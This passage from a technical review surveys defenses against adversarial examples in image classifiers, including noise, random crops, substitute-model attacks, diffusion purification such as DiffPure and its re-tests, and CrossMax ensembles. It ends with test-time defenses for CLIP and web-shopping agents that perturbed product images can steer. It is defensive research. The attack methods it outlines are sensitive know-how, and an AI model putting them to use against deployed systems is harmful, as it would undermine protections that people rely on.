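| Square Attack | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |

They concluded that averaging has a limited effect, which fits the results for NES but not for Square Attack. Averaging cut Square Attack's failure rate by more than half on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, successful Square Attack runs also needed fewer queries on average, 223 instead of 380.

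NES gained little from ten repeats because it used μ = 0.001. By the formula above, it would need about 800 repeats to reduce the noise to the level of the signal. Qin and colleagues also point to a term in their bound that remains however often the attacker repeats a query. That term probably reflects a loose bound, because averaging unlimited repeats would give the attacker the exact mean of f over the noise, which is an ordinary function without randomness.

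They then compared defenses, tuning the step size and the number of repeats for each attack. One version of the noise defense first fine-tunes the network on noisy pictures, so that it can tolerate ν = 0.05. These are the failure rates of Square Attack:

| Defense | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack fails | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
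| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 92.4% | 37.8% | 71.2% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 49.9% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% |

Noise stopped only about one attack in ten on an ordinary network. It was more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it raised the attacks' failure rate by about 23 points on both datasets and lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points. No white-box test of a random transformation has shown a lasting gain of that size.

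### Cropping and rotation instead of noise

*Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) replaces the noise with two of the transformations that EOT had defeated in white-box tests. One crops out a random part of the picture, at least 80% of it, and enlarges it to full size. The other rotates the picture by up to 10 degrees in either direction. All the networks were adversarially trained, and most were also trained on such crops or rotations.

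The attacker ran Square Attack for 10,000 steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 12.75/255, averaging ten outputs at each step, for a total of 100,000 queries per image. After each step, the testers checked whether the defended system, combining ten draws, misclassified the image.

| Defense added to adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 9.8% | 8.6% |
| Noise | 53.5% | 18.1% | 14.8% |
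| Crop and resize | 53.5% | 27.5% | 16.4% |
| Rotation | 54.4% | 25.6% | 15.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the best transformation was rotation, which beat noise by 0.9 points. That is nine images out of 1,000, so it could be chance. On ImageNet, the best was cropping, which beat noise by 9.4 points, a much more convincing gain. Cropping also had higher clean accuracy, at 59.9% compared with 56.7% for noise.

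A smaller CIFAR-10 network had 36.1% robust accuracy with no transformation, 26.6% with a fixed 10-degree rotation, and 49.8% with random rotation and voting. Unpredictability therefore helps here, whereas Lucas and colleagues found it mostly unnecessary in white-box tests of smoothing.

Combining many draws also matters. When the same network classified each picture with a single draw, accuracy under attack was only 26.4% with cropping, again worse than with no transformation. This is probably because the attack succeeds at the first wrong answer, and the attacker gets up to 10,000 tries. Ali and colleagues therefore also ran an attack that continues to the end and is judged by a vote over 100 draws. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 62.8% with cropping and 54.3% with noise.

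Voting makes the query budget look larger than it is. In the test, each query returned the scores from one random draw, while the final label came from a vote over ten. If a deployed system reported the combined scores from ten draws, one query would give the attacker about as much information as ten queries did in the test. Qin and colleagues avoided voting for this reason.

Ali and colleagues also report that noise, unlike the transformations, is vulnerable to an attacker who averages 50 answers. With 50 answers, rotation beat noise by 3.7 and 4.6 points on two CIFAR-10 networks. But they tested neither network with ten answers, so the results do not show how much the extra averaging weakened each defense. They leave transfer attacks and averaging over more than 500 answers to future work.

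### Attacks that need only the top label

A company can also withhold the scores and return only the label. A label-only attack starts from a picture that already has a wrong label and moves it toward the original, using binary search to find where the label changes. It then tries small random steps from that boundary. The label shows which side each step lands on, and the attack combines many of these labels to estimate the boundary's direction.

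Random transformations also interfere with this attack, because labels near the boundary change from one random draw to the next. Ali and colleagues found Square Attack more effective than label-only attacks against random inputs, so hiding the model's scores probably makes these defenses harder to attack.

Label-only attacks are a greater threat to defenses that alter the scores after classification. For example, multiplying all the logits by one positive number changes the scores but not the top label, so it doesn't hinder a label-only attack. Ali and colleagues left out one defense that alters scores, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, because earlier work had shown that label-only attacks defeat it. Researchers still propose such defenses. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive tactics get past the previous leading defense against score-based queries, and proposes a discontinuous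 mapping to disrupt the attacker's optimization. It reports better results on ImageNet than earlier defenses, even in its worst-case adaptive tests. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also address score-based attacks.

Attackers may be able to work out secret preprocessing from a system's answers. Ali and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini in which unknown resizing, cropping or rounding weakened label-only attacks until the attacker identified the preprocessing this way. The study covered only fixed transformations and ℓ2 perturbation budgets.

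### Training a substitute on the defense's answers

An attacker can avoid noisy gradient estimates altogether by training a copy of the target. Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defenses this way, including BaRT. The attacker has some or all of the training pictures, but no weights and no scores:

1. Discard the true labels, send the pictures to the defense and record the labels it returns.
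2. Train a small network, the substitute, on those labels.
3. For each picture, make a new one by moving every value by 0.1 in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's gradient for that label. Add the new pictures to the set, which doubles it.
4. Repeat for four rounds of training, then run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the results to the defense.

Labeling each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures once to train the substitute takes about 400,000 queries. Ali and colleagues allowed the same number for just four pictures. Once the substitute is trained, an attacker can use it against any number of pictures without further queries.

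The table shows accuracy under an untargeted iterative attack with momentum. The attack was computed on a substitute model trained with all the data. According to the published version of *Beware the Black-Box*, the perturbation budgets were 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing.

| Dataset | Transforms per picture | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
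| CIFAR-10 | No defense | 92.8% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 85.7% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 75.1% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 61.1% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.7% | 38.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No defense | 93.6% | 11.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 90.4% | 33.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 82.9% | 38.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 78.2% | 41.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 71.4% | 36.5% |

BaRT raised accuracy under the substitute attack by 12 to 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 31 on Fashion-MNIST. A single transform gave most of the benefit, and the longest chains did worse than chains of medium length. In the white-box test by Rathbun and colleagues, however, accuracy kept rising up to ten transforms. Because the substitute attack never uses the defense's gradients, this difference supports the view that long chains mainly disrupt the gradients that white-box attacks use.

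Mahmood and colleagues combined random resizing and padding with an extra classifier that takes the outputs from many random draws as input. The defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 24.9% against adversarial examples made on a substitute model, one point below the undefended network. A defense of this type can therefore slow a query attack considerably and still give no protection against a substitute-model attack. Ali and colleagues added their crops to adversarially trained networks, and that combination might be more robust.

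Qin and colleagues had left out transfer attacks because, they argued, attackers rarely have the target's training data. The results partly support this choice. On CIFAR-10, the same attack left the undefended network with 79.3% accuracy when the attacker had 1% of the training images, and 25.9% when the attacker had all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, however, a quarter of the training data was almost as effective as the full set, reducing accuracy to 13.5% compared with 11.1%.

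Secrecy also protects less when the deployed network is public. Qin's team and Ali's team both tested networks that anyone can download, so an attacker who recognized the network could compute perturbations on a copy with EOT, without querying the deployed one. An attacker who lacks the same weights can often succeed with perturbations computed on other public networks, as the transfer attacks on the guided denoiser showed.

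### Choosing among several defenses

Perturbations do not always transfer well between differently built defenses. Rathbun and colleagues found that the best attack on one defense fooled the others only 21.6% of the time on average. They used this result to design a system that chooses among defenses at random, with probabilities derived from game theory.

Their method, Game theoretic Mixed Experts, fills in a table with the accuracy of every defense under every attack. A linear program then finds the probabilities that give the highest accuracy against the worst attack in the table. Take this invented case:

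| | Attack designed for A | Attack designed for B |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 45% | 90% |
| Defense B | 90% | 30% |

Defense A alone guarantees 45%. If the defender uses A with probability 4/7 and B otherwise, both attacks leave 64%.

Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access to all the defenses and included a new attack, MAGE, that combines the gradients of several defenses and averages over their random transforms. The mixture of defenses kept 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45% for the best single defense, and 24.5% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 11%. When the system could also reject a picture if its networks disagreed, these figures rose to 82.3% and 57.4%, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defender. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.2% to 82.9% with this option.

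The guarantee covers only the attacks in the table. In the invented case, a new attack that left A at 40% and B at 25% would reduce the mixture to 34%, which is lower than A alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag found such an attack for the random ensembles of Pinot and colleagues, so the 63% is an upper limit on the mixture's robustness until someone has searched as hard for a stronger attack.

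## Purifying images with diffusion models, and other recent designs

Purification uses a generative model, a network trained to produce pictures like the natural ones in its training set, to move the input toward such pictures before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Noise, crops and filters, by contrast, treat every picture the same way. If an attack pushes a picture slightly outside the natural range, moving it back should remove the perturbation. The classifier needs no retraining, and the generative model never trains on attacks, so the defense, unlike adversarial training, is not tied to one kind of perturbation.

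PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues re-tested in 2018, already worked this way. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used an energy-based model, a network U that gives natural-looking pictures low values. Their defense repeats one small update 1,500 times:

x ← x − (τ²/2) · ∇U(x) + τ · noise

Each update moves the image toward lower energy and adds a little Gaussian noise. With 100 updates or fewer, the defense had almost no effect. With 1,500, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.1% on clean images and 54.9% under an attack that combined BPDA and EOT at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% for adversarial training under PGD. But the attack replaced the whole chain of updates with the identity function when computing gradients, so nobody had yet computed the gradient through the updates themselves.

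### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the energy-based model with a diffusion model. Their defense, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input x, up to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1, with the same formula as in diffusion-denoised smoothing: x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · noise.
2. Run the diffusion model backward from t* to 0. At each small time step h, the model estimates the score s(x, t), the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable, and the defense updates x ← x + (βh/2) · (x + 2s(x, t)) + √(βh) · noise, where β sets the noise level at that time.
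3. Classify the result.

DiffPure typically denoises an image in about 100 small steps and classifies one purified copy, with no proof of robustness. The certified defense of Carlini and colleagues instead denoises in one step and votes over many copies.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps, far more than the attacker's perturbation budget of 8.

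### Choosing the amount of noise

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise steadily shrinks the statistical difference between clean and attacked images. Noise does the same to any two groups of images, including cats and dogs, so too much of it erases the object and the diffusion model fills in a different one, while too little leaves the perturbation in place.

*NADD* (2026) illustrates the second danger with natural data clustered around two values, 1 and −1. An input of 1 should come out of the defense as 1, but if the noise pushes it below zero, the reverse process will probably take it to −1. With the usual schedule, that happens to 0.2% of inputs at t* = 0.1, 8% at 0.2 and 21% at 0.3.

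A second theorem from Nie and colleagues bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*, so it is smallest at t* = 0, where the defense does nothing. The theorem therefore explains why t* must not be too large, but it does not show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

The best value of t* has to be found by experiment. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied t* from 0.03 to 0.3 on CIFAR-10. As t* increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until t* = 0.2 and then fell.

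### The claimed results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 random draws, on 512 images each from CIFAR-10 (perturbation budget 8/255) and ImageNet (4/255). The last column gives the best adversarially trained network in their tables that used no extra data.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
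| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 73.6% | 43.2% | 35.5% |

DiffPure's lead over adversarial training was much larger against attacks not used in that training. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 19.2% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack and 4.8% under an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values. DiffPure had 70.9% and 55.0%.

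In a side experiment, they ran the reverse process without adding fresh noise at each step. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. This leaves it unclear whether the noise helps to remove the perturbation or mainly hinders the attack.

### Why the defense is hard to test

Every part of DiffPure is differentiable, so in principle an attacker can follow the gradient through all the denoising steps. In practice, the standard way of computing a gradient stores the intermediate values of every network run. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of GPU memory. Evaluators have tried four ways around this:

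- BPDA with the identity function skips the purifier on the backward pass. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains why this works badly here. JPEG compression and blurring leave a picture nearly as it was, but a diffusion model makes structured changes even to clean pictures.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a second equation that retraces the purification and recomputes the intermediate pictures. It is exact in theory, but the numerical solver introduces errors.
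- A surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that its gradient fits in memory.
- Checkpointing stores only the picture after each step and recomputes the rest when needed. This gives the exact gradient but takes more time.

The randomness multiplies the computation an attack needs. With 100 denoising steps, 20 draws and 200 PGD steps, attacking one picture takes 400,000 forward runs of the diffusion model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, needed about seven days on eight GPUs to attack 1,024 ImageNet pictures with 20 draws and 200 steps. They see this much computation as an obstacle for attackers. But it comes to about 80 minutes of GPU time per picture, which is a burden for a researcher testing a thousand pictures but not for an attacker who needs only one.

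*DiffAttack* (2023) found that defenses with a short diffusion process were vulnerable, and attributes this partly to their gradients being easier to compute. If so, a longer process may do better partly because it is harder to test.

### The first re-tests

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws per step. The defense kept 74.4% accuracy when the gradients came from the adjoint method and 46.8% when they came from the surrogate process. AutoAttack left 63.6%, so the standard attack was again weaker than well-tuned PGD against a randomized defense.

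Other purifiers lost more accuracy. GDMP, a diffusion defense that uses guidance to keep the image close to the input during denoising, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under the surrogate attack. Its accuracy would have been 38.4% without guidance and was only 6.9% with another form of guidance, although both forms raised clean accuracy. This makes sense because pulling the image toward an attacked input also restores some of the perturbation. DISCO, which uses a small network to predict clean pixel values, fell from 47.2% to 0%.

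Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together than separately. Lee and Kim found the opposite. An adversarially trained network had 69.0% robust accuracy alone, 58.2% when its inputs were first purified with t* = 0.1, and 53.0% with t* = 0.2.

On ImageNet, their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.7%, close to the 40.9% claimed for the same type of classifier, but the attack ran for only 20 steps. Liu and colleagues tested a similar purifier with a different classifier, and accuracy fell from 46.9% to 35.3% when they raised the attack steps from 20 to 200 and the draws from 10 to 20.

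Lee and Kim also proposed a defense that purifies the image eight times in a row, with less noise in the early rounds, and combines ten such runs. It kept 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nine points more than DiffPure but ten fewer than the best adversarially trained network of the same size. On ImageNet it kept 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training.

### Corrected gradients and repeated tries

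*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reported errors in the existing checkpointing code. In some versions, rounding probably made the backward pass use slightly different times from the forward pass. Others ignored the gradient through the guidance. Kassis et al. wrote a corrected version and used it to run AutoAttack on 256 images from each dataset.

For an attacker with a single try, the correction changed little. These are the CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure at 8/255, though the classifiers and picture samples vary:

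| Test | Attack and gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* (2024) | PGD, exact | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact | 48.0% |

Kassis and colleagues present their 48.0% as a fall from 62.1%, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues. But in Liu and colleagues' table, 62.1% is the result for a DiffPure model with additional training, and plain DiffPure gets 56.0%. Three re-tests with different methods agree that DiffPure's robust accuracy on one try is at most about 46–48%.

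A stricter way of counting gives much lower figures. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates the risk from attackers who resubmit a picture. Kassis and colleagues therefore purified each attacked picture ten times on CIFAR-10 and eight times on ImageNet. Under one measure, they counted the attack as successful if any copy was mislabeled, and under the other, if the majority vote was wrong.

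| Defense | Accuracy if one error is enough | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 12.1% | 29.7% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 21.1% | 32.8% |

The first column strongly favors the attacker because the attack checked for errors at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first success. A CIFAR-10 image therefore had to survive as many as 1,000 purifications, and some of the attack's successes may be chance errors, as with AutoAttack's stopping rule. The majority vote is less sensitive to chance and recovers part of the lost accuracy.

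Wang and colleagues also argue that averaging gradients over all purifications misleads an attack because only some purifications are vulnerable, so they designed their attack to target those. With corrected gradients, the attack reduced the accuracy of DiffPure's majority vote to 38.3%, which differed from the standard attack's result by three images. Against GDMP, it did worse than the standard attack. Correct gradients evidently mattered more than a specialized method.

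MimicDiffusion is the clearest case of a wrong gradient. It generates a picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the attacker's gradient has to pass through the guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, and differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original evaluation, which reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, therefore had no meaningful gradient. When they restored the missing path, robust accuracy fell to 25.8% under a majority vote over 128 copies, and to 2.7% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure.

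Kassis and colleagues explain these failures with a theorem. The denoising network, like any other network, makes errors on some inputs, so an attacker can perturb the input to steer the purifier toward an image that the classifier mislabels. They summarize the theorem by writing that the attack optimizes the weights of the diffusion model, but the attack changes only the input.

Their last attack replaces the pixel budget with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, and makes smooth changes that spread over neighboring pixels. Even with majority voting, DiffPure kept 0% accuracy on ImageNet and about 3% on CIFAR-10. These results weaken the case that purification protects against unforeseen kinds of attack, but they don't test the claims at 8/255 or 4/255, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more than that. They don't favor adversarial training either,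 since an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure kept only 0.8%. *TARO* (2026) confirms that standard diffusion purifiers collapse under this attack and reports that its own purifier holds up substantially better.

### Is the protection in the denoising or in the noise?

Liu and colleagues tested whether diffusion models remove perturbations or merely make them hard to compute. They gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defense would use. They also compared a DDPM purifier, which adds noise before and during denoising, with a DDIM purifier, which adds it only before.

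When the attacker knew the initial noise, DDIM lost almost all its robustness, but DDPM kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise from the denoising steps. This difference suggests that the initial noise alone does not explain the robustness of both purifiers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defense relies mainly on randomness and that its ability to purify can be weak. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* is consistent with this conclusion, since its response maps show that purifiers rarely restored the original image and more often smoothed the perturbation into a consistent direction.

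Lucas and colleagues had concluded the opposite after testing DiffPure with fixed noise. The later result suggests their attack was too weak.

However, the experiment shows somewhat less than Liu and colleagues conclude. Once the attacker knows every random number, DiffPure is an ordinary deterministic network without adversarial training, and such networks nearly always fail. The result shows that each run of the purifier has adversarial examples within the budget. But a white-box attacker needs one perturbation that works for most runs. In the tests by Kassis and colleagues, even the most successful attack at 8/255 failed to find one for about 38% of the CIFAR-10 images. Such perturbations may not exist for those images, or the gradients may still be too noisy for the attack to find them.

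Liu and colleagues propose strengthening both sources of protection, the denoising and the randomness. To improve the denoising, they train the diffusion model on perturbations computed against a classifier. This raised DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 200 PGD steps from 48.9% to 55.8%. It also helped when the attacker knew the random numbers, so the gain does not come from randomness alone. On ImageNet, the same training added only half a percentage point. They also propose adding more randomness to increase the variance of the attacker's gradients. The Barrage of Random Transforms followed the same strategy, and attacks using momentum overcame most of its protection.

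### Many resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defense inspired by the eye, which makes tiny movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution. The defense turns each CIFAR picture into four copies, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, varies its contrast and color slightly, and scales it back to full size. A single network receives all four copies together.

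The defense also uses predictions from the middle layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack changes the last layer's prediction from "dog" to "car", the predictions from earlier layers are still mostly "dog". They therefore trained a small classifier on each of many layers and combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

Suppose two layers score cat and dog at (5, 3) and (4, 2), and an attack has driven a third layer to (0, 20). The average is 3 for cat and 8.3 for dog, so averaging picks dog because of one layer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining score in each class, which is zero for both. Last, it takes the median score in each class, or the third-highest if the layers come from one network. The median is 0 for cat and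 −2 for dog, so cat wins.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that ensembles of three networks, without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses. Attacks on the system also added recognizable features of the target class to images, which researchers had previously seen with robust networks.

For a single network on CIFAR-10, their table lists 43.8% in the column for AutoAttack's second attack but 53.1% as the final robust accuracy, which is a reason for caution. The figure probably rose because the evaluation classified the attacked images again with fresh noise, and many perturbations that had worked once no longer did.

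In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained single networks with the released code. They first checked whether the original attack was strong enough by replacing the network's last layer with one trained so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the pictures.

They then built a better attack out of known parts and tested it on 100 pictures from each dataset:

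| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from computing adversarial examples without CrossMax and then testing them on the full defense. CrossMax passes on only one layer's score for each class, and that layer keeps changing, so it hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The recognizable changes were real but were poor evidence of robustness.

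Zhang and colleagues did not test the groups of three networks or the adversarially trained versions, because the trained models were not public. Fort found a bug in the first version of their report that had allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it.

### Defenses for CLIP and web agents

Recent designs apply these ideas to vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, and are usually tested on CLIP. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that CLIP turns a picture and a set of captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, then chooses the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Retraining such a large model takes a lot of computation, so a defense that acts only at test time is attractive.

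*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) presents the first such defense, a counterattack that uses PGD to alter the input image in the defender's favor. The paper notes that adaptive attacks have circumvented test-time defenses for other models. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), this defense and two later ones assume that the attacker targets CLIP without any defense. That paper calls this the standard white-box setting, but such an attacker is oblivious to the defense. Even in this setting, *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) finds that the counterattack gives limited robustness against 100 steps of PGD.

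*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses noise and small spatial changes to decide whether and how strongly to correct a picture. Class probabilities stay stable under small changes when the picture is clean and vary more when it has been attacked. An attacker who knows this could try to make the attacked picture stable too, much as Tramèr and colleagues defeated the detector that measures how logits respond to noise.

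Two recent papers did test adaptive attacks. *ATAC* (2025) corrects CLIP's embedding of an image using altered copies of it. It reports an average lead of nearly 50% over other defenses across 13 benchmarks. Against adaptive attacks, it claims only "nontrivial robustness" that exceeds that of other test-time defenses.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies agents that read web-shop pages, where a seller might alter a picture to influence them. Its adaptive attack computes two perturbations per page, one in the pixels and one made of smooth changes, and counts the worst result on fresh noise. On 60 pages, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% against an attacker unaware of the defense and 8.3% against the adaptive attack. With Gaussian noise, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively. The sample is small, but the 95% range for JPEG under the adaptive attack, 1.7% to 16.7%,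 lies entirely below the range for the unaware attacker.
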